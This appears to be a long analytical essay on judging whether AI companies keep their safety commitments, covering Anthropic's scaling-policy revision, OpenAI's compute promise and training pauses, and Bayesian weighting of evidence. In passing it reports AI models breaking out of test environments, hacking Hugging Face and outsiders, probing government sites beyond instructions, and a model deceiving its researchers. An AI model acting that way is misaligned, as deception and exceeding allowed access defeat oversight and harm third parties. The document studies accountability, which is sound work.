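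King and Lenox warn that a shared code can work as a "smoke screen". If every company follows the same code on paper, outsiders find it harder to pick out the bad ones. But their study covers only emissions, and members may have done better on other parts of the code, such as preventing accidents.

In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the criticism by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would now verify a new security programme. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes need impartial checks and pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. He adds that a federal government report credited the research with helping Responsible Care to improve. Publishing a poor score can therefore do some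 good even if the companies had bad motives for signing up.

### Why the price of a promise matters

A company that keeps a cheap promise shows little about its principles, because an opportunist would usually keep it too. Suppose a principled company keeps 99% of its cheap promises and 90% of its expensive ones, while an opportunist keeps 95% and 30%. An outsider who starts with even odds that a company is principled should be about 60% confident after it keeps ten cheap promises, and 75% confident after it keeps a single expensive one. If it breaks the expensive promise instead, the outsider's confidence should fall to about 13%.

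An assessor should therefore record whether the company kept each promise and how much it stood to lose at the time by keeping it. That amount can rise suddenly. A company loses nothing by keeping a promise to hold back dangerous models while it has none, and not much while it has few customers. It stands to lose a lot when one of its models reaches the danger level just as a rival releases a better model. An opportunistic company would keep the promise until then, so its record would look spotless.

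Companies don't often break an expensive promise openly. They are more likely to revise it first, which lets them truthfully say they are following their policy. Some revisions are honest, because people learn things after making a promise.

### Telling an honest revision from a retreat

Suppose a furniture maker has promised to use only wood from certified forests and now wants to change the promise. An assessor can compare four things.

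The company might announce the change to its promise a year before its next large order of wood, or in the week it finds that certified wood won't be available in time. Early notice lets customers and staff object or leave, and it makes it less likely that the company is dropping the promise simply because it has become hard to keep.

The reasons a company gives for dropping a promise can help show whether the promise was sincere. If it stops buying certified wood because it discovered that the certifier takes bribes, it has learned something new. If it complains that certified wood is more expensive, it knew that when it made the promise and could have said then that it would stop if the price rose too far. An honest company can also fail to think ahead, but it would probably admit the mistake.

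When a company replaces a promise, the new one should restrict the same conduct as the old one. Otherwise, the company can easily make up for a lost restriction with a long list of other good things. Moving to a stricter wood certifier protects forests at least as well as before, but promising to "use responsible wood where practicable" doesn't.

*Who gains?* A revision that makes things harder for the company needs little explanation, while one that saves it a lot of money needs good answers to the other three questions. It helps to look at several revisions together. If some tighten the policy and others loosen it, the company may be learning, but if they all loosen it, the company is probably drifting towards what suits it.

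### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels by how much catastrophic harm they could do, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

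Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out recommendations for the whole industry but says that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | It promises a delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards and it doesn't |
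| If rivals have dangerous models | That does not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one | That can help to justify going ahead, with the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Future safeguards | Anthropic must have them in place before going further | Many are public goals, on which Anthropic grades its own progress |
| Publication | Test results, where possible | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

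The company's main reason is that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Futurism quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the US government had done little about AI safety, and that no company could build some of the later safeguards alone. It cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which describes the highest standard of protection against theft as "currently not possible".

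Anthropic does fairly well on notice. It says it changed the policy before reaching the levels at which the old promise would have forced it to stop. But it published the new version the day it took effect, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand. They also have to trust its account of how close it was to those levels. An assessor would want to know what the board had learned by February about Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic held back in April.

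Its reasons are weaker, because most of them were foreseeable. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and it wrote then that their dangerous models would not excuse its own, because that reasoning leads to a race to the bottom. It allowed for substantially loosening the policy only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. Ordinary commercial rivalry is far less serious than that. The difficulty of the later safeguards is also an odd reason to drop the promise, because the promise was about what Anthropic would do if it couldn't build them in time.

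Problems with the tests are a better reason for dropping a promise to pause, since a company can discover them only by trying the tests. But uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous justifies caution at least as much as it justifies dropping the promise. Anthropic says that when its test results were unclear, it put the stricter safeguards in place anyway.

The replacement is stronger in some ways. Outside reviewers of the risk reports must have no financial interest in Anthropic and will publish their criticisms. If the company relies on its rivals' behaviour to justify a risk, both its directors and its trustees have to approve. But the old promise could require Anthropic to halt a training run, whereas many of its new duties are useful but only require it to explain what it is doing.

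Anthropic gained freedom to keep developing models when stopping had become far more expensive. In September 2025 its revenue was running at about $5 billion a year. By the end of July 2026 the rate was more than $65 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. A pause would have put the growth at risk, but not all of that revenue, because under the 2023 policy existing customers would have kept the models they already had. Anthropic had also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and an assessor should ask what it did to keep that promise.

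Critics argue that a promise to stop is worth little if it lapses when stopping becomes costly. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who said the new policy avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But in the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will later want to be free.

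Anthropic could have avoided much of this criticism by keeping the promise and quietly defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet. It says it considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. An opportunist would have been drawn to that option, so the open revision is some evidence of honesty.

Some critics think Anthropic had already weakened its safeguards in that way. Its third safety level, which includes protections against people who want to build biological weapons, first applied to one of its models in May 2025. That month the company narrowed the level's security standard, so it no longer had to protect its model weights against sophisticated insiders, such as its own staff. It said that theft by insiders added little to the risks in question. This may be correct, but the timing was poor, because the standard was about to apply for the first time. A post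 from the same month is titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. "Quietly" is a little unfair, since Anthropic lists the change in the policy's public record of revisions. Earlier revisions had both tightened and loosened the policy. In 2024, for example, the company added a danger threshold for models that can speed up AI research but allowed more time between tests.

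The 2026 revision was mainly a retreat, though Anthropic made it openly and gave a serious argument for it. The company may be right that pausing alone would do no good, but outsiders now know that it will not promise to fall behind its rivals for the sake of safety, and they should read its other promises with that in mind.

Amodei rejected the Pentagon's ultimatum two days after the new policy took effect, so assessors shouldn't conclude that Anthropic will give up any commitment under pressure. A company can care a great deal about one commitment and much less about another, which is why assessors should score them separately.

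Dropping the promise also doesn't undo the good it did. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026, and it publishes marked-up copies showing the changes.

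### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who said that it never got anything close to that and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

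Even the team didn't know how to calculate the number in the promise, so the promise is harder to check than it looks. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end.

The percentage also applied only to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100,000 chips. On the 5% reading, the team should have had 5,000. If OpenAI's total then grew to 300,000 chips, those 5,000 would be less than 2%. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1% to 2% of computing power. Whether such a low share broke the promise depends on the total used to calculate it and on which reading OpenAI intended.

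On the most generous reading of the promise, OpenAI still had three years to keep it when it disbanded the team. It could have done so by giving the computing power to others working on the same problem. To judge whether it did, outsiders would need to know how much computing power that work received after May 2024. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

This revision does worse than Anthropic's on most of the four tests. Kahn reports no public notice that the promise had changed and no new figure to replace the old one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did give something like a reason, writing that the company would concentrate on testing the models it was developing and put less emphasis on theoretical work about future ones. That is a respectable approach to safety research, but OpenAI could have taken it and still set aside a fixed share of its chips. The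 company also benefited from the change, because it could use the chips for its products.

The promise also seems to have depended on one man. Kahn's sources said Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. He voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and stopped working at OpenAI after Altman returned. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after that, though one said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

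### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In 2026 OpenAI did something close to what Anthropic had once promised to do. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. In July its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, and it now thought that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

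On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. A few hours later it paused the training of its latest models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had acted outside its assigned tasks.

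These were real decisions, and they came at an awkward time. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter to $6.7 billion, well behind Anthropic's $11.5 billion, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion. Some investors were already disappointed. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks a model does without human help. It also estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

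But OpenAI gave up only the extra sales that GPT-6.1 would have brought in over a few weeks or months, which is much less than the whole income from a leading model. The August pause was short, and Altman said it would delay only later releases. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so customers could still buy a very good model while GPT-6.1 was shelved. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by November.

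An opportunist would also have had good reasons to hold the model back. Few businesses want to give their accounts to software that lies and exceeds its instructions. After the Hugging Face attack, another incident could have brought lawsuits and harsher laws. OpenAI could also expect political credit from lawmakers who were pressing AI companies to slow down, though not from President Trump, who wasn't. The decision shows that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a launch, but it is weaker evidence of principle.

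Some sceptics quoted by Liu suspect companies may cite safety to explain away training runs that went badly. That theory doesn't fit the shelved model very well. A company embarrassed by a weak model could say it needed more work, and would be unlikely to tell customers and regulators that it had built one that deceives people. Capability scores from before the safety tests would help settle the question.

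OpenAI's condition for resuming training after the September pause is hard to check. It said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and nobody outside the company can measure its confidence. Its aim for the new monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity is a much better indicator, because an auditor with access to the logs could count how often the system does so.

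The same auditor could check whether OpenAI wrote down its standard before testing GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed it, and whether GPT-6.2 Astra then had to meet the same standard. If OpenAI lowered the standard between September and November, it may only have postponed the release of a model with similar faults.

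## Comparing public commitments with conduct out of sight

A company's internal test records are useful evidence partly because the company did not write them for its customers. Responsible conduct improves a company's reputation only if people see it, so an opportunist has little reason to spend money on conduct that will stay hidden. Suppose a supermarket advertises that it pays farmers fairly. It is evidence against principle if its buyers privately press the same farmers for discounts, and evidence for principle if they help farmers through a bad harvest and the supermarket never mentions it.

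Companies know that secrets can come out, so good conduct is strongest as evidence of principle when the company thought nobody would ever look. Suppose a safeguard that customers never see costs $10 million, and being caught without it would cost $100 million. If the company sees a 5% chance of being caught, skipping the safeguard has an expected cost of only $5 million, so an opportunist would skip it. At a 20% chance, the expected cost is $20 million, and even an opportunist would pay for the safeguard.

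A company may behave well out of sight because it is good business, or it can keep a good deed quiet and reveal it at a convenient moment. An assessor should therefore give the most credit for hidden conduct that cost the company money and that someone else made public. The emails in which Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's two bans to the Pentagon come close to this, since outsiders can read them only because the dispute went to court.

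### Charity grants and committee seats

Companies publicise their gifts to charity but seldom explain why they chose one charity over another. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) investigated whether large US companies give to charities that matter to politicians who are useful to them. They used the tax returns of 324 corporate foundations from 1998 to 2014. The returns list each foundation's larger grants but do not link them to members of Congress, so voters and reporters would struggle to notice a pattern.

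They mainly tracked committee seats in the House of Representatives. For each company and each two-year Congress, they identified the issues on which the company spent most on lobbying, then counted how often those issues fell to committees that a district's representative sat on. If companies use charity to win influence, they should give more to charities in a district when its representative joins a relevant committee, and less when the representative leaves it.

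Bertrand and colleagues compared each foundation's grants to a district with its grants to the same district at other times, because comparing different districts could be misleading. Bank of America, for example, has many employees in New York and would support charities there anyway, while New York's representatives may seek seats on the Financial Services Committee because finance matters to their voters. The researchers also controlled for changes in the district that affected all the companies, and for changes in each foundation's total giving.

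When the measure of relevant issues rose by 10%, grants to charities in the district rose by about 0.4%, and contributions to candidates from the company's political action committee (PAC) rose by about 6.4%. Both effects were larger for politicians who were among the most senior members of a committee. Grants for education and human services showed a clear increase, while those for the arts, health and the environment did not.

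This method could still make a coincidence look like influence. A company might open a factory in a district and start supporting charities there just as the local representative joined a committee that deals with its industry. Bertrand and colleagues reply that committee seats depend largely on seniority and on other members' departures, which are hard to predict. The result was slightly weaker but still held when they kept each company's lobbying interests fixed, so that only changes in committee seats could affect the measure.

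They also studied corporate giving when representatives left the House through retirement, death, scandal or defeat. A departing representative's successor starts with little seniority, so the district becomes less useful to companies. Charitable grants were about 5% lower in the departing member's last term, and PAC contributions about 27% lower. Both recovered as the new member gained seniority. The percentages are rough because most foundations give nothing to most districts, but the two kinds of giving followed similar paths.

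The third method uses politicians' personal ties to charities. Members of Congress must disclose positions they hold at nonprofits, such as seats on their boards. A nonprofit with such a tie was more than four times as likely to receive money from a corporate foundation, even after Bertrand and colleagues controlled for its size, location and field. Because politicians may simply join the boards of charities that are good at raising money, Bertrand and colleagues also looked only at charities with ties to Congress. A foundation was more likely to support one of these when the politician sat on a committee that the foundation's parent company lobbied.

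In 2010, for example, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a California congressman. Baca sat on the Financial Services Committee, and Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over card fees. The grant may have had nothing to do with the fees. The study can show a pattern across thousands of grants, but not why a company made any particular one.

To estimate how much corporate charity is political, Bertrand and colleagues assumed that all PAC giving is political. If all charity were political too, it would respond to committee seats as strongly as PAC giving does. Its response was only 6.3% as strong (0.040 versus 0.637), which suggests that 6.3% of it is political. NBER's *Corporate Money in Politics* (2018), a summary of an earlier draft, put the share at about 7%. Companies give far more to charity than to candidates, so even this small share exceeds their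 PAC giving. On average, a foundation gave $21,360 to charities in a district during each Congress. About $1,350 of that would be political, compared with $509 from the company's PAC. If the same share applies to all US corporate charity in 2014, about $1.1 billion of it was political.

The estimate assumes that a committee seat raises the value to a company of PAC giving and charitable giving by the same proportion. If a seat raised the value of PAC giving by twice as much, the political share of charity would be 12.6%. A less demanding version of the main analysis gives 15.9%. The estimate also assumes that all PAC giving is political, so it is too high if executives make some PAC contributions out of personal conviction. Companies give most of their charity directly, without having to name the recipients. A company that wanted to hide a favour would probably use a direct gift, which the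 study could not observe.

The remaining 94% is not necessarily principled. Gifts meant to influence state governors or foreign governments would not vary with seats in the House. Other gifts may attract customers and staff, or reflect what investors want the company to do on their behalf. Some may go to causes the company's executives happen to like.

### Managers who do good with shareholders' money

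Cheng, Hong and Shue (2023), in *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, tested whether managers spend company money on their own causes. They used a 2003 US dividend tax cut, which made good works more expensive for managers who owned shares.

Suppose an executive owns 2% of a company that gives $10 million to a cause. If the company had paid the money out as dividends, the executive would have received $200,000 before tax, keeping $130,000 with a 35% dividend tax or $170,000 with a 15% tax. Cutting the tax from 35% to 15% therefore makes the same gift about 31% more expensive for the executive, although the company still pays $10 million.

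After the tax cut, companies in which managers and other insiders held moderate stakes had larger falls in their social responsibility ratings and larger rises in market value than other companies. It makes sense that the effect was strongest at these companies, because an executive with hardly any shares would barely have noticed the change, and one with a very large stake was already paying much of the cost of good works.

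These cuts are hard to explain as reputation management. If the last dollars spent on responsibility had each earned more than a dollar in goodwill, managers who cared more about profit would have had no reason to cut them. The cuts are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the owners wanted the company to make the sacrifice. They fit Friedman's complaint that executives spend other people's money on their own causes. But the result applies only to those last dollars, so the rest of the spending may still have been profitable or had the owners' support. Ratings are also only a rough measure of conduct.

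An assessor who finds that a company did something good without publicizing it should ask who wanted it done and who paid for it. Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders on most matters but do not own the whole company, so they could put safety ahead of profit while others bore part of the cost. The safety work would be just as real, but outsiders should then be more concerned with how long the founders will stay than with whether the other shareholders share their values.

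### What Anthropic asked Congress for

Lobbying often happens in private, so it is a good place to check whether a company asks legislators for what it advocates in speeches. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and criticises a reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team.

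Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had supported overriding state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be "scalpel-like". He said the draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and liability to the states, and that Anthropic would revise it to make clearer that states could also regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI then criticised Anthropic's response, saying the draft would override significant parts of state law and that its wording seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems.

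The draft would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, with support from an independent evaluator's assessment. Cimino compared this to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards, and said the power needed a safeguard against abuse. Mowshowitz objected that some AI accidents may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He also pointed out that the government would have to rely on an evaluator the company chose. Anthropic's public and private positions differed less on how much harm a model would have to threaten before the rules applied. Cimino said the threshold came from California law, and Anthropic had openly supported California's SB 53.

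The clauses on state law and on blocking models could hurt Anthropic the most, so an opportunist would have wanted to weaken them. The draft is therefore some evidence against the company, but not strong evidence, because the bill also contained provisions that Calvin considered good, and Mowshowitz thought it was stronger in some ways than the Frontier Act, on which it was modelled.

A company can also sincerely lobby for a weaker rule than it would like. Cimino said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't limit regulation at the state or federal level. If Anthropic thought a strong bill would fail, it might have preferred a modest one that could pass. Records from the congressional offices could test this explanation. If the offices were asking for a weaker bill and Anthropic resisted, the draft was a compromise. But if they would have accepted stronger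 powers than Anthropic offered, the explanation looks more like an excuse.

There may also be private evidence in Anthropic's favour. In his October reply to Calvin, Amodei said that the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. An opportunist would be unlikely to lobby privately for tougher rules on itself, unless it expected them to hurt its rivals more. Letters or notes from legislators' offices could confirm what the company requested. Amodei also accepted that Anthropic could have better handled both the draft bill and a letter telling Congress that a misconfiguration best explained incidents of Claude hacking outsiders. The company later retreated from that letter.

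### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Internal warnings let outsiders see how a company weighed safety against its schedule before it knew the outcome. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures.

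Yang (2026), summarizing the report for the Chinese site DoNews in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, adds that outside researchers had found flaws that exposed staff messages, source code and users' ChatGPT conversations. The researchers said OpenAI did not take their reports seriously at first. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and acts on reported flaws at once. He also said that it needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its development.

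In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) called for OpenAI to replace its management. But newspapers are much more likely to report a warning if it comes true. A company that acted on 95 of every 100 warnings would still ignore five, and if one of those preceded an accident, reporters would write about that one. To judge OpenAI fairly, an assessor would need to know how many similar warnings its executives received and what they did about the others.

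Even so, the reason the executives gave is informative. According to the New York Times report, they cited the release date. If they had instead argued that the existing monitoring was adequate, they might just have made a technical mistake. They gave their reason privately, with no audience to impress, so it is better evidence of their priorities than the company's public statements about safety.

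OpenAI published its own account of the breach on 26 August, a month before the newspaper report, and that account supports part of the story. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the test continue. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

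OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its account, but that credit is limited because Hugging Face already knew about the break-in and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was about to release its own detailed report. An opportunistic company that expected METR to reveal the failures would have wanted to admit them first. But OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate, which a company determined to hide its conduct would have avoided. Comparing OpenAI's account with the employees' emails would be useful. If the account described the technical signals but omitted the warnings to executives, OpenAI was less candid about its management than about its models.

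### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang was a programme manager.

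OpenAI said that three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information, and told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. It has not published the details. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. A joint letter from the three says he took care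 to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three also deny leaking concerns about the Astra model to the news site The Information.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three fired employees believe OpenAI used pretexts to punish them and fear it will retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denies both.

People who have just lost their jobs want to protect their reputations, and may be preparing a legal claim. OpenAI has similar reasons to defend itself. It may also have good reasons not to discuss former employees in detail, although it has publicly accused them of misconduct. The researchers' account is more useful for now because some of it can be checked. If Wang asked for her access to be removed, for instance, the IT department should have a record of it.

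Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a rule on confidential information and the company can still enforce that rule only against people who annoy it. An assessor with access to personnel records should look for employees who shared sensitive information for commercial reasons, perhaps with a customer or a supplier. If OpenAI only warned them, the dismissals look like punishment for safety work, but if it fired them too, its explanation becomes much more believable.

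AI companies can have good reasons for strict secrecy rules. They have to protect users' conversations, and publishing an unpatched security flaw would help attackers. Secrecy is more suspicious when a company also hides such material from outsiders who have promised to keep it confidential. The researchers warned in their letter that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting what auditors can see. The researchers' interpretation will be more plausible if OpenAI cuts access for METR and other evaluators, and less plausible if they keep the access they had.

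The dismissals may also make future evidence harder to find. According to the letter, current employees are afraid to speak up, as one would expect when a company escorts colleagues out without giving them written reasons. Fewer complaints from OpenAI's staff over the next year would therefore be little reassurance to outsiders.

### Whether Anthropic acts on what its leaders believe

Nate Soares (So8res) compares Anthropic's conduct with its leaders' stated beliefs, which doesn't require leaks. He points out that leaders of AI companies acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. They justify building the technology anyway by saying they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors.

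Soares says he is unsure whether that justification works. He argues that anyone who relies on it has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make the race necessary. He thinks that if Anthropic's leaders believed what they say, they would be telling the public plainly about the danger and using all their influence to end the race, and that they are doing neither. According to Soares, when the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he really believed AI could kill everyone, Amodei turned to what Jacob Coxon had meant by resigning. Amodei insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic, a claim Coxon disavowed almost immediately.

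Soares signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, so he is not neutral, but anyone can check his argument against public interviews. The argument is weakest when it demands that a company do everything in its power, because hardly anybody meets that standard. An awkward answer on television may also reflect caution or poor preparation. The argument is harder to dismiss if it claims only that Anthropic's leaders, if they think the danger is this large, should accept large commercial losses to reduce it, and that outsiders should be able to find examples of those losses.

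The best reply is Amodei's October answer to Calvin, written about a month before Soares published his post. Amodei argued that the race to the top works far better when the company leading it has some of the most advanced models, because rivals then have to take notice of its practices. On this view, Anthropic has to compete hard in order to change the circumstances. He defended large purchases of computing power as ordinary business and said the company's costly safety decisions outweighed the conduct Calvin criticised. Those decisions included strong safeguards against biological weapons and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

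*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) rejects the company's strategy but accepts that commercial success gives Anthropic a great deal of influence over policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. In CA23's account, Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. But CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, the plan would leave very little time for the research, even if everyone at Anthropic sincerely believed in it.

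Amodei's reply explains why a company that fears AI might still build it. But it can also justify almost any commercial decision, since each one helps Anthropic stay at the frontier. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left in 2026, describes this problem in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He believes that the company's founding premise was sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he came to think that people who trust Anthropic more than its rivals find it easier to compromise on safety to keep it ahead. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

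By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research that makes models more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing ahead as desirable. The company's decision to drop its promise to pause fits that pattern. Its leaders may have changed their minds for good reasons, but each change also made it easier to compete. People who leave a company have a reason to justify their choice, as do those who stay, but Zarkesh's testimony is more credible because he defends his former colleagues' motives while criticising the results.

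Outsiders could separate sincere strategy from rationalisation by asking Anthropic what it would refuse to do to stay at the frontier, and recording the answer before the company faces the choice. They could also track what it asks Congress for. Amodei has published an essay calling for AI companies to pace the frontier, but the leaked draft bill did not include all of the company's proposals. Cimino said some, including those in the essay, were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into legislation. That was a reasonable answer in October 2026. If later drafts still don't limit the pace of development, Soares's criticism will be harder to answer.

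## Combining the evidence in one assessment

An assessor who has looked into a company's withdrawals, contracts, promises and lobbying will usually have some findings in its favour and some against it. The assessor needs to weight these findings rather than just count them, because a withdrawal that the company kept up at a loss is much better evidence than a signature on a pledge.

Calder, an invented company that sells AI models, signed a safety pledge that all its rivals also signed. It announced that it would leave a country whose government used its models to track dissidents, and it has stayed out for two years at a net loss of $40 million. Meanwhile, it weakened a promise to let outside experts test every model before release. Keeping that promise would have cost it a net $300 million. Legislative records show that its lobbyists asked for the same rules that its chief executive calls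 for in speeches. These figures are made up to show how the method works, and an assessor would have to estimate them for a real company.

### Likelihood ratios

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely that evidence is if the company is principled than if it is an opportunist. If 60 out of 100 principled companies in Calder's position would announce the withdrawal, and 40 out of 100 opportunists would, the ratio is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. A ratio above 1 favours principle, a ratio below 1 favours opportunism, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

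The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives a version of Bayes' theorem that uses these ratios. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds here are the probability that Calder is principled divided by the probability that it is an opportunist, so odds of 1 mean a 50% chance that it is principled and odds of 3 mean a 75% chance.

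| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability that Calder is principled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 | 50% |
| It signed a pledge that all its rivals signed | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| It announced a withdrawal | 1.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| It kept to the withdrawal at a loss | 3 | 4.5 | 82% |
| It weakened its promise on testing | 0.4 | 1.8 | 64% |
| Its lobbying matched its statements | 1.5 | 2.7 | 73% |

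The pledge gets a ratio of 1 because an opportunist had every reason to sign it. An announcement that fails the four questions about whether a company actually made a decision should also get a ratio close to 1. Staying out at a loss gets a higher ratio because an opportunist does so only while it expects the reputational return to cover the forgone profit. That ratio is only 3 because outsiders may have underestimated the return. A ratio of 0.4 for the weakened promise would be right if 30% of principled companies and 75% of opportunists would have weakened it under the same pressure.

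An assessor can easily consider only one half of the ratio. At the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died, a paediatrician put the chance of two natural cot deaths in such a family at 1 in 73 million. The court convicted her of murder, and she later won on appeal. Hampson (2026), in *Combatting Bayesian Criticism*, points out that the court neglected how rarely a mother kills both her babies. Someone who argues that an opportunist would hardly ever give up $40 million has also considered only one half, since many principled companies wouldn't give it up either.

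### Counting the same evidence twice

The table overstates the evidence in Calder's favor by counting the announcement and the two years of staying out as separate pieces of evidence. The second depends on the first, because a company can only keep to a withdrawal it has made.

Suppose 48 of the 60 principled companies that would announce the withdrawal would keep to it at a loss, as would 16 of the 40 opportunists that would announce it. Dividing 48 by 16 gives the ratio of 3, which already includes the announcement, so multiplying it by the announcement's own ratio of 1.5 counts the announcement twice. An assessor can either use the 3 alone or multiply 1.5 by a ratio for continuing after the announcement. That ratio is 2, because 80% of the principled companies that announced would continue, compared with 40% of the opportunists, and 1.5 times 2 is again 3. Correcting the mistake lowers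 Calder's odds of being principled from 2.7 to 1.8, and the probability from 73% to 64%.

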